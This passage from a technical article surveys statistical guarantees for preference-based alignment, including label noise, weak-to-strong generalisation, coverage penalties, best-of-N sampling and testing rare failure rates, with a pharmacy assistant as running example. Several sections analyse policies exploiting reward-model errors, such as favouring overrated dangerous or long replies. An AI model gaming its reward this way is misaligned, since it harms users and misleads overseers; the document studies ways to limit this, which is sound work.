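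Knowing more about each user helps. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for services that can give different replies to different people. With enough data, it achieves the same limit within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, the value at which there is no loss. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method can't help a group that the developer has not identified.

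Another option is to ask each person for more information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise choices.

### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose three labellers rank replies A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself.

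Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that such cycles are the only obstacle to a reward that agrees with every majority. They also proved that, under a common model of random rankings with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A single cycle among thousands of responses rules out a perfect reward, but a fitted reward might still make few mistakes, or only unimportant ones.

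### Wrong labels

Some labels are mistakes. If labellers press the wrong button 20% of the time, a reply that should win 90% of its comparisons with another reply wins 74% of them (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The better reply still wins most comparisons, so with enough data the fitted reward ranks the two correctly, although it understates the gap. More generally, under the formula in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), random errors weaken the signal and reverse it only if they affect more than half the labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports much the same scaling trend with and without random noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels.

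Random errors can still do damage when data is limited. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random and measured the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Swapping 16% of the labels halved this gap for a small reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. The models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

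*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers deliberate rather than random errors, allowing an attacker to alter any fraction ε of the comparisons. Its method discards the fraction ε that fits the reward worst, then chooses a policy cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. As with other attacks on a fixed fraction of the data, collecting more data does not drive the bound on the policy's loss to zero. In one of the paper's settings, the bound is proportional to d^(3/2) × √ε, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features and 1% of comparisons corrupted, this is about 26,000 before constants, which is vacuous on any ordinary reward scale.

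*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) proves that its method recovers the true reward as data accumulate, if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. This condition would fit wrong labels rising from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million, but not a steady error rate of 1%.

### Errors that all labellers share

Suppose few labellers can spot a dangerous drug interaction, and 70% of all labellers choose a confident reply that overlooks it. The fitted reward for the dangerous reply is then higher than for the alternative by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Collecting another million labels would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

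No statistical method can correct this from the labels alone. The 70% of labellers who prefer the confident reply may have recognised that it is better, or they may have been fooled into preferring a worse one. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so any procedure that uses only them to pick a winner is equally likely to pick the confident reply in each case and cannot be reliable in both.

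Using several kinds of labeller helps only if their errors differ. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for a group of imperfect supervisors, showing that disagreements among them reveal how their errors differ but not an error they all share. Finding a shared error requires either some labels from a more reliable source or a way to make answers easier to judge. Proposals such as having AI models debate in front of a human aim to make answers easier to judge.

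### Can a model learn to do better than its teachers?

Another hope is that a capable model will infer what its teachers meant and ignore their mistakes. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by GPT-2, a much weaker model standing in for human supervisors. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation, but it did worse than when it learned from true labels.

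Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the best-known theorem about it:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. A developer can measure the misfit, and therefore the guaranteed improvement, without any true labels.

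It has four conditions:

- The task is to predict a number, with squared error as the loss.
- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set also belongs to it. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer.
- The set contains the true function.
- The student finds the function in the set that fits the teacher's labels best over the whole distribution, not just on a sample.

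The proof is geometric. The student's function is the point in the set closest to the teacher's function. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By an extension of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

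Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but its extra error terms shrink only with the fourth root of the sample size. If the complexity of the student's set is about 4,096, the largest of these terms is about 0.45 with 100,000 examples, ignoring constants. That would be much larger than the improvement of 0.10 in the example.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund, 2025) extends the result to classification, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does not require the convex set. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) instead proves that a student can correct its teacher if wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. For a type of two-layer network, *Quadratic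 Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies settings in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth.

The guaranteed improvement depends on the student failing to copy the teacher. It is zero if the student can reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, because the misfit is then zero. For linear students, Li and Cai show that the student inherits in full any error it can represent, and may filter out the rest. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors.

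This is discouraging when the teachers' mistakes come from human bias, because a preference for confident or flattering replies is a simple pattern that a large language model can easily learn. A more capable student is more likely to have the truth among the functions it can learn, but it is also better at copying its teachers' mistakes.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a different model. When the weak labels are biased, some error remains however much data the strong model trains on, even if it revises the labels first. They describe another procedure that would converge to the truth, but concede that it may be impractical for real tasks.

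A developer deciding how much weight to give each of m supervisors may need only a few clean labels. Li and Cai show that at most m − 1 unknown quantities determine how many are needed, whatever the size of the student. With five teams of labellers, there are at most four such quantities. The result applies to linear students, so it is only suggestive for full fine-tuning.

### What the pharmacy chain can prove

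The chain can still prove a lower bound on how often its reward model predicts its labellers' choices. Suppose it assigns pairs to labellers at random, sets aside 10,000 of its 100,000 comparisons at random, and fits the reward model to the rest. If the model correctly predicts 70% of the choices set aside, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that it would predict at least 68.8% of these labellers' choices on pairs of the same kind. This does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct, the features to be fixed or the labellers to agree, because the chain finishes fitting the reward model before testing it.

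The result guarantees only what these labellers would choose, not that their choices are good, because labellers who overlook a drug interaction in the training data will overlook it in the test data too. Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists when people supply only comparisons. That doubt may be fair for tone or style, but whether two medicines are dangerous together does not depend on which reply the labellers preferred, so the chain needs pharmacological evidence to establish it.

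## Does an accurate reward model lead to a good policy?

Labellers usually compare replies generated by the reference policy, so a fitted reward model is most accurate on such replies. Policy optimisation then favours high-scoring replies, including some that the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore have a small average error and still lead to a bad policy. Several theorems bound the resulting loss, but the bounds depend on how far the policy moves from the replies that people judged.

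### A loss that more data does not remove

Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four replies, which we can apply to the pharmacy chain by labelling the features. Suppose that naming a dose lowers a reply's true reward by 1, because the assistant doesn't know the customer's weight or other medicines, and that a warm tone raises it by 0.1. The true reward is then 0 for the plain reply, 0.1 for the warm one, −1 for a plain reply that names a dose, and −0.9 for a warm reply that names a dose.

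Labellers compare the two dose-naming replies with each other n − 1 times, but compare the neutral dose-naming reply with the plain one only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the labeller picks the worse reply in that one comparison. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives naming a dose a positive weight, since no other comparison affects that weight. A greedy policy, which always gives the reply with the highest estimated reward, will then name a dose, and its true reward will be at least 1 lower than that of the best reply.

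For large n, the expected loss is at least about 0.27, and further comparisons of tone can't reduce it. The theorem states a loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500. As n grows, the average error over the compared pairs shrinks towards zero because only one pair in n depends on the badly estimated weight, so the reward model looks more accurate even though the policy doesn't improve.

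### Pessimism

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism, which means scoring poorly sampled replies by a low estimate of their value. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep every list of weights that is consistent with the comparisons at the chosen confidence level, not just the most likely list.
2. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any of those lists gives it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

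In the example, we can measure every reward relative to the plain reply. Thousands of comparisons give a precise estimate of the value of a warm tone, so the low estimate for the warm reply is close to 0.1. Only one comparison provides information about the value of naming a dose, so the low estimates for the other two replies are far below zero. The pessimistic policy therefore gives the warm reply.

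No labeller ever saw that reply. Its reward estimate is precise only because the linear model assumes that warmth adds the same amount whether or not a reply names a dose. If that assumption is false, the guarantee fails too.

The proof is short. Write J for a policy's true average reward, L for the low estimate, π̂ for the chosen policy and π* for the best one. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)]

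The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest low estimate. The last is at most zero whenever the true weights are among those kept, which has probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the loss is no larger than the amount by which the low estimate understates the best policy's value. If the comparisons cover that policy's features well, this amount shrinks as 1/√n.

The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*. The method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, but it may miss an excellent policy that they don't cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They acknowledge that developers can't run the procedure directly on a neural network, because nobody knows how to search every set of weights consistent with the data.

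### From reward error to policy error

A more general limit needs no linear features. Let e(y) be the absolute error in the estimated reward of response y, and let ε² be the average of e² over responses from the reference policy. To find the average error under a new policy π, reweight the reference policy's responses by the ratio π/π_ref and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average of e under π = average under π_ref of (π/π_ref) × e ≤ √(average under π_ref of (π/π_ref)²) × √ε²

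The average inside the first root is the coverage coefficient C, which is also the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π itself. So

average reward error under π ≤ √(C × ε²)

If π is the reference policy, C is 1. If π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely writes, C can be enormous.

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest case to calculate. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. This makes any response at most N times more likely than under the reference policy, so C is at most N. With N = 100 and ε² = 0.01, a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which is vacuous on that scale. A sharper calculation for scores without ties gives C = N²/(2N − 1), or about 50, which lowers the bound to 0.71.

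That is not very reassuring, and the real error can come close to it. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's replies are confident but dangerous. Their true reward is 0, but the reward model gives them 1. It scores every other reply correctly, and below 1. The mean squared error is then 0.01. With 100 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one is dangerous, and whenever that happens the system returns a dangerous reply. With 500 draws, the chance is more than 99%.

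A better method can only partly avoid this. It can aim for a more sensible policy, but it can't compete with a poorly covered one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for any method and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case in which the method does worse than some policy with that coverage by at least ¼ × √(C × ε²).

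### Why a KL penalty is too weak

The usual defence against over-optimisation is the KL penalty, which averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, whereas the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. If training raises a reply's probability from one in a million under the reference policy to 10%, that reply adds 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.2, to the KL divergence, but 0.1 × 100,000, or 10,000, to the coverage coefficient. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still be poorly covered by the data.

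Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example in which this matters, worked through here for 10,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent reply (reward 0.5) half the time and a useless one (reward 0) nearly all the rest of the time. Each of two other replies has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being given. One of these is excellent (reward 1) and the other has reward 0, but the developer doesn't know which. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the comparisons equally well, and maximum likelihood may choose the wrong one.

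If it does, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.05 gives the bad rare reply 69% of the time. Adding a coverage penalty of the same strength lowers this to about 0.05%. Doubling τ instead also helps in this example, lowering the figure to about 1.5%. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a harder case in which no KL penalty strength works, because a weak penalty lets the policy exploit errors and a strong one keeps it from learning enough.

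A coverage penalty works because it grows faster than the possible error. The error is at most √(C × ε²), which grows with the square root of C, while the penalty τ × C grows in proportion to C. The error can therefore exceed the penalty by at most ε²/(4τ). With ε² = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, this limit is 0.05 for every policy, however large its C.

### χ²-preference optimisation

Developers can add this penalty by changing one line of a common training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

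r(x, y) = τ × log z + (a term that depends only on the prompt), where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The last term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. So DPO replaces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in τ × log z, and finds the policy that makes the observed choices most probable.

χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, and clips extreme differences. The new term corresponds to penalising the χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. The logarithm stays for a technical reason. It keeps every probability above zero, without which the substitution would not be valid, and any positive weight on it up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

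With this change, a large shift in probability requires a much larger difference in estimated reward. A response becomes 100 times more likely when its estimated reward is 4.6τ higher under DPO, or about 104τ higher under χPO, than that of a response whose probability doesn't change. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty could multiply a response's probability by up to about 500 million, while the limit for χPO is around 20, ignoring constants.

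The main theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all π* at once and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ √(C × s) + τ × C + s/τ, where s = V² × e^(4R) × ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here C is the coverage coefficient of π*, n is the number of comparisons, R is the maximum reward, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. V is an upper bound on the differences in reward that those policies imply. The second term accounts for a penalty that is too strong, and the third for one that is too weak. Setting τ to √(s/C) balances these two terms and makes the whole bound proportional to √(C × s).

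The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst coverage among all the policies that training could produce, whereas the bound for χPO depends only on coverage of the comparison policy. Poor coverage of other policies therefore does not weaken the χPO bound.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- One true reward, between 0 and R, produced everyone's choices through the Bradley–Terry model.
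- The comparisons are independent, and the reference policy wrote both responses in each pair.
- The policies that training could produce include the best one for the true reward under the combined penalty.
- For each of those policies, the implied rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V. Developers can measure and control this.
- Training finds the policy that fits the comparisons best.

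The ideal τ also depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Choosing τ without C still gives a valid bound, but the bound then has C² instead of C under the root. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the ideal τ from data.

They tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts with a model of one billion parameters, using GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline. These are the average percentages of comparisons won over three runs:

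| Penalty strength τ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the first row, which uses typical settings for DPO, the difference is within the noise. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training is long, as the theory predicts. It still suffers from over-training, and its win rate fell from 56.5% to 48.0% over four passes at the higher penalty strength. The experiment supports the method, but it covers only one task and uses a small model and an automated judge.

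### How many comparisons would the theorem require?

Take a reward range of 1, V = 2, a coverage coefficient of 10 and a target loss of 0.1. The 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings of a 7-billion-parameter model make ln |Π| about 78 billion. Setting √(C × s) to 0.1 and ignoring the unstated constant gives

n = 10 × 4 × e⁴ × 78 billion / 0.01 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶

If the developer freezes the model and trains only 4,096 weights, ln |Π| falls to about 45,000 and n, the number of comparisons needed, falls to about 10 billion. The pharmacy chain has 100,000 comparisons. Even if it labeled one pair from each of its 10 million yearly conversations, it would need a thousand years to collect 10 billion. With the comparisons it has, the bound on the loss for 4,096 weights is about 31, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

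These figures reflect a limit of the theorem rather than the method. The theorem treats every setting of the weights as a separate policy that might fit the data by luck, although a huge number of them behave almost identically. χPO worked in the summarisation experiment with far fewer than 10¹⁶ comparisons. The theorem currently explains why a coverage penalty helps, but it doesn't certify any model of realistic size.

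It also takes for granted that training finds the best-fitting policy. For a large neural network, no one can check this.

Without a single true reward, group preferences can go in circles, and the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats, as in Nash learning. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that data covering such a policy are no longer enough to learn one, because showing that nothing beats a policy also requires data on its rivals. In their example, the data cover an unbeatable policy well, but for every learning method and any number of comparisons, there is a possible set of preferences under which some rival beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time, averaged over possible data sets.

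### Is best-of-N sampling a good method?

Best-of-N requires no further training, which makes it popular, and recent theory reaches opposite verdicts on it depending on what it measures.

Huang, Block and colleagues measure the expected true reward. In their analysis, drawing more responses raises the chance of including a good one, but also the chance of including one that the reward model overrates. Their bound on the loss has a term proportional to C/N, which falls as N grows, and a term √(N × ε²), which rises. Even with the ideal N, best-of-N's loss can scale as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method has a loss proportional to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to a thousandth would also cut the best method's loss to a thousandth, but would cut best-of-N's loss only to a hundredth.

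They propose an alternative that applies the χ² penalty when the model generates a response. The method uses the scores of a first batch of responses to set a cutoff, then draws a second batch and accepts a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Because this probability grows linearly with the score, not exponentially, a few overrated responses cannot dominate the selection. The method achieves the best possible rate if the developer sets τ well, and for any fixed τ its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. On grade-school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the alternative's did not fall.

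Sriraman and Block revisited the question in 2026, and Block is an author of both papers. They measure the system by its win rate, which is how often its response has a higher true reward than one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model by how often it ranks two typical responses in the wrong order, rather than by its squared error. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler alternative. They add that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the χ² method in the 2025 experiments.

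The two results are compatible because a win rate counts a response that loses by a little the same as one that loses by a lot. The 2025 lower bounds involve rare responses whose rewards differ greatly from their estimates, and these responses hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block also prove that a low rate of ordering mistakes does not limit the loss in expected reward.

According to both papers, best-of-N exploits reward errors when N is large. To limit this, Sriraman and Block draw N responses and return one at random from the top 1/M. This makes any response at most about M times more likely than in a single draw, however large N is. In the example with 1% dangerous replies, best-of-1,000 returns a dangerous reply almost every time, while choosing at random from the top tenth of 1,000 draws (M = 10) returns one about 10% of the time. The developer still has to choose M without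 knowing how common the errors are. With M = 100, the method would again return dangerous replies nearly always.

Win rate is the wrong measure for the pharmacy chain. The system that chooses from the top tenth beats the reference policy in 86% of comparisons, but it gives ten times as many dangerous replies. Optimality for win rate is reassuring for tone or style, where there are only small preferences to measure. When one kind of mistake is far worse than the others, expected reward is a better measure, provided that the reward reflects how bad the mistake is.

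### When a few errors are extreme

The coverage bound assumes that ε² is finite and, in practice, small. Reward errors may instead have a heavy tail, where very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A KL penalty then offers almost no protection.

Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy could copy the reference policy 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise pick a response overrated by more than a million. Its average score would rise by about 150, while its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.003. Its true quality would barely change, because almost all its responses would be the same as before. By picking more extreme responses less often, the policy could raise its score without limit while its divergence shrinks towards zero. The same method works for any tail that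 shrinks more slowly than exponentially, and no value of τ prevents it.

A coverage penalty does detect this, because the policy's coverage coefficient is about 10 billion.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) shows that KL divergence limits the gain in reward when the reference policy's rewards have light tails. If the tails are sub-Gaussian, meaning they shrink at least as fast as those of a bell curve, the gain grows at most with the square root of the divergence. The paper also extends the limits to the true reward, where the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

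Developers can satisfy the tail condition by clipping scores to a fixed range. For any quantity between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of K can change the average by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1, which is a useful guarantee for a policy that changes very little. At a divergence of 2, the limit reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, because a quantity between 0 and 1 can't change by more than that. The standard upper bound on the divergence of best-of-100 is ln 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6, which is too large for a useful guarantee. Clipping also doesn't affect the 1% of dangerous replies in the earlier example, because their scores were already within the range.

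### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's replies, retraining the reward model on them and optimising again. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can reinforce the reward model's errors, even though the new comparisons ought to correct it where the policy has begun to exploit it.

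In Gauthier and colleagues' analysis, each reply receives a score now and also changes the data on which developers will retrain the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates long replies. A policy trained to account for retraining would discount the high scores for length, because new comparisons would soon lower them. Standard training ignores this effect and optimizes only the current score. Gauthier and colleagues derive an exact expression for the missing term, which measures how adding a given reply to the training data would change the policy's overall reward.

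They call the resulting failure alignment collapse. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training first moved towards the ideal response and then drifted away. Collapse was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network often helped a lot. This fits the intuition that a reward model with too little capacity can't be right everywhere, so fitting the latest replies can make it worse on others.

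The exact correction requires too much computation for a large model, so the researchers tested two approximations on a one-billion-parameter language model, using another model to simulate the human labellers. After 500 rounds, a third model judged answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The version that had access to the simulated labellers during the correction won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The version that developers could use in practice, which estimates the correction from how the reward model has just changed, won 55%, with ties on nearly half of the questions.

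None of this is a statistical guarantee. The derivation shows what standard training leaves out but doesn't bound the loss after any number of rounds. It also assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, so that there is a single best fit. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false for large neural networks.

### Does fresh feedback restore coverage?

If the problem is that people haven't judged the kinds of replies the policy now gives, collecting new comparisons is the obvious response. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove a result that supports it. Under a KL penalty, a policy that comes close to the best achievable objective must also cover the best policy well:

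C ≤ 1 + κ × (shortfall in the penalised objective) / τ

Here C measures how well the current policy's replies cover those of the best policy. As training improves the policy, new data should become more informative about the best policy's replies. If successive policies approach the optimum on average, then a policy trained from scratch on all T of their comparisons has a gap to the optimum that shrinks as 1/√T, regardless of the number of possible replies.

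The result requires the KL penalty. Without it, a policy could be nearly optimal while always giving the second-best reply, and its data would then contain no information about the best one.

The constant κ limits the theorem's usefulness because it grows like e^(2R/τ). With a reward range of 1 and τ = 0.1, κ is about 500 million, and the policy would have to be within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum to guarantee a coverage coefficient of at most 2. With τ = 1, κ is about 9, and being within 0.1 of the optimum guarantees a coefficient below 2. But a penalty that strong prevents the best policy from making any reply more than 2.7 times likelier than under the reference policy, so the theorem is informative mainly when training changes the policy little.

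New comparisons are probably still worth collecting, since actual coverage may be far better than the bound, but they can't correct errors that all the labellers share.

### A limit that does not depend on the reward model

One guarantee holds even if the reward model is completely wrong. Best-of-N can return a dangerous reply only if at least one of its N draws is dangerous, so if the reference policy gives dangerous replies at a rate p, best-of-N gives them at a rate of at most N × p. More generally, if a policy makes no reply more than M times as likely as the reference policy does, its rate of dangerous replies is at most M × p.

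The pharmacy chain could use this to meet its target of one seriously harmful reply per 100,000 conversations. With best-of-10, it would need to show that the reference policy gives such a reply at most once in a million conversations. That takes about ten times as many test conversations as showing that the finished assistant meets the target, so the chain would do better to test the finished assistant directly.

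## How low a failure rate can testing prove?

Testing a finished model gives the simplest provable guarantee in the alignment pipeline. The pharmacy chain stops changing its assistant, draws a random sample of conversations and counts the seriously harmful replies. The proof requires that the test conversations be independent and represent the ones the claim covers, and that graders recognise harmful replies correctly. It needs no assumptions about the network itself.

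### Testing without a failure

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test with no failures is therefore evidence against any rate that would have made that result improbable. Ruling out every rate for which the probability is below δ leaves

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is roughly 3 divided by n. The audit of filtered documents used the same formula.

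The chain wants a limit of 1 in 100,000. Solving (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = 299,572, so the chain needs about 300,000 conversations without a seriously harmful reply. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15 billion to give a margin that small, because it doesn't account for rare events varying less than common ones.

If the test finds r failures, the limit is the value of p at which the probability of r or fewer failures drops to δ:

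Σ (from i = 0 to r) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations from n. The chain needs about 474,000 conversations if there is one failure and about 630,000 if there are two.

The chain should choose between these plans before it starts testing. If the assistant's true failure rate is one in a million, ten times better than the target, it would still fail the 300,000-conversation test 26% of the time, but it would fail a 474,000-conversation test that allows one failure only 8% of the time. Starting with the shorter test and extending it after a single failure gives an assistant at exactly 1 in 100,000 two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence level from 95% to about 92%.

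At five minutes per conversation, grading 300,000 conversations takes 25,000 hours, or about a dozen people working for a year. This is expensive but feasible, since nurses and physicians helped to evaluate roughly 300,000 calls in the healthcare study mentioned earlier. Old logs are not quite enough for the test, because what a customer types next depends on what the assistant has just said. A pilot with real customers avoids this problem, and the chain handles 300,000 conversations in about 11 days. The result would then apply to customers like those in the pilot, but not to a flu season that changes what people ask.

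### Why ordinary error bars fail

Many evaluations calculate their error bars using the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve. If a fraction p̂ of n cases fail, the usual 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). When no cases fail, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero, which implies that failure is impossible.

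In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on 80,000 small simulated data sets with known success rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For simple yes-or-no results, they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples. The exact method, the binomial formula above, tends to give intervals wider than necessary, which is acceptable for a safety limit.

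Bowyer and colleagues consider the usual bell-curve formula adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. That many cases is not enough when failures are rare, because the formula's accuracy also depends on the number of failures. Suppose the chain finds one failure in 300,000 conversations. The formula gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.9 per 100,000, which would meet the target, but the exact limit is 1.6 per 100,000, which would miss it. If the true rate were exactly 1 per 100,000, a test of this size would produce zero or one failure about 20% of the time, and in each of those cases the bell-curve limit would be below the true rate.

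### Related test questions

Suppose the chain's staff write 1,000 scenarios, such as a parent asking about a feverish toddler, and generate 300 variants of each. If variants of the same scenario nearly always succeed or fail together, 300,000 conversations without a failure provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and the limit is 0.3%, or 300 times the target. If the correlation within a scenario is only 0.05, the standard correction for clustered samples gives an effective sample of about 19,000 and a limit of roughly 16 per 100,000.

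Evaluators can estimate this effect with a clustered standard error, which multiplies the deviations from the overall average for each pair of questions in a cluster. But when no question fails, every deviation is zero and so is the correction, so evaluators can't learn from a perfect score how strongly failures cluster. Even when some questions fail, Bowyer and colleagues found that both the ordinary and clustered formulas fell short of their stated confidence level on small data sets.

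As the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) suggests, a thousand more scenarios would help the chain far more than another 300 variants of each existing one. Drawing conversations individually at random from real traffic removes the difficulty.

### Below the rates that testing can reach

Engineers met this limit long before language models. Civil aircraft have a standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could demonstrate such a rate for complex software. If a program has run for time t₀ without failing, and the observer starts from a prior meant to represent ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

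t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must already have run that way for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, an assistant with 300,000 clean conversations has about a 3% chance of getting through the next 10 million without a harmful reply. The chain's target allows about 100 harmful replies a year, so this result is compatible with its plan, though it would rule out a promise of no harmful replies.

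Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion by calculating test times. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would be expected to run for about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

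Littlewood and Strigini consider whether other evidence could fill the gap, such as a developer's unbroken record of success. After n successes in n projects, an observer who started with no knowledge of the developer's success rate should put the probability of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good products in a row, that observer should still see a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh falls short. Finding and fixing bugs also gives diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In test data from one command and control system, 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

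Butler and Finelli examine running several separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the programmers all found the same part of the problem hard, the true figure might be once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably still show no joint failures, so the wrong calculation would look confirmed. In the best-known experiment, which ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

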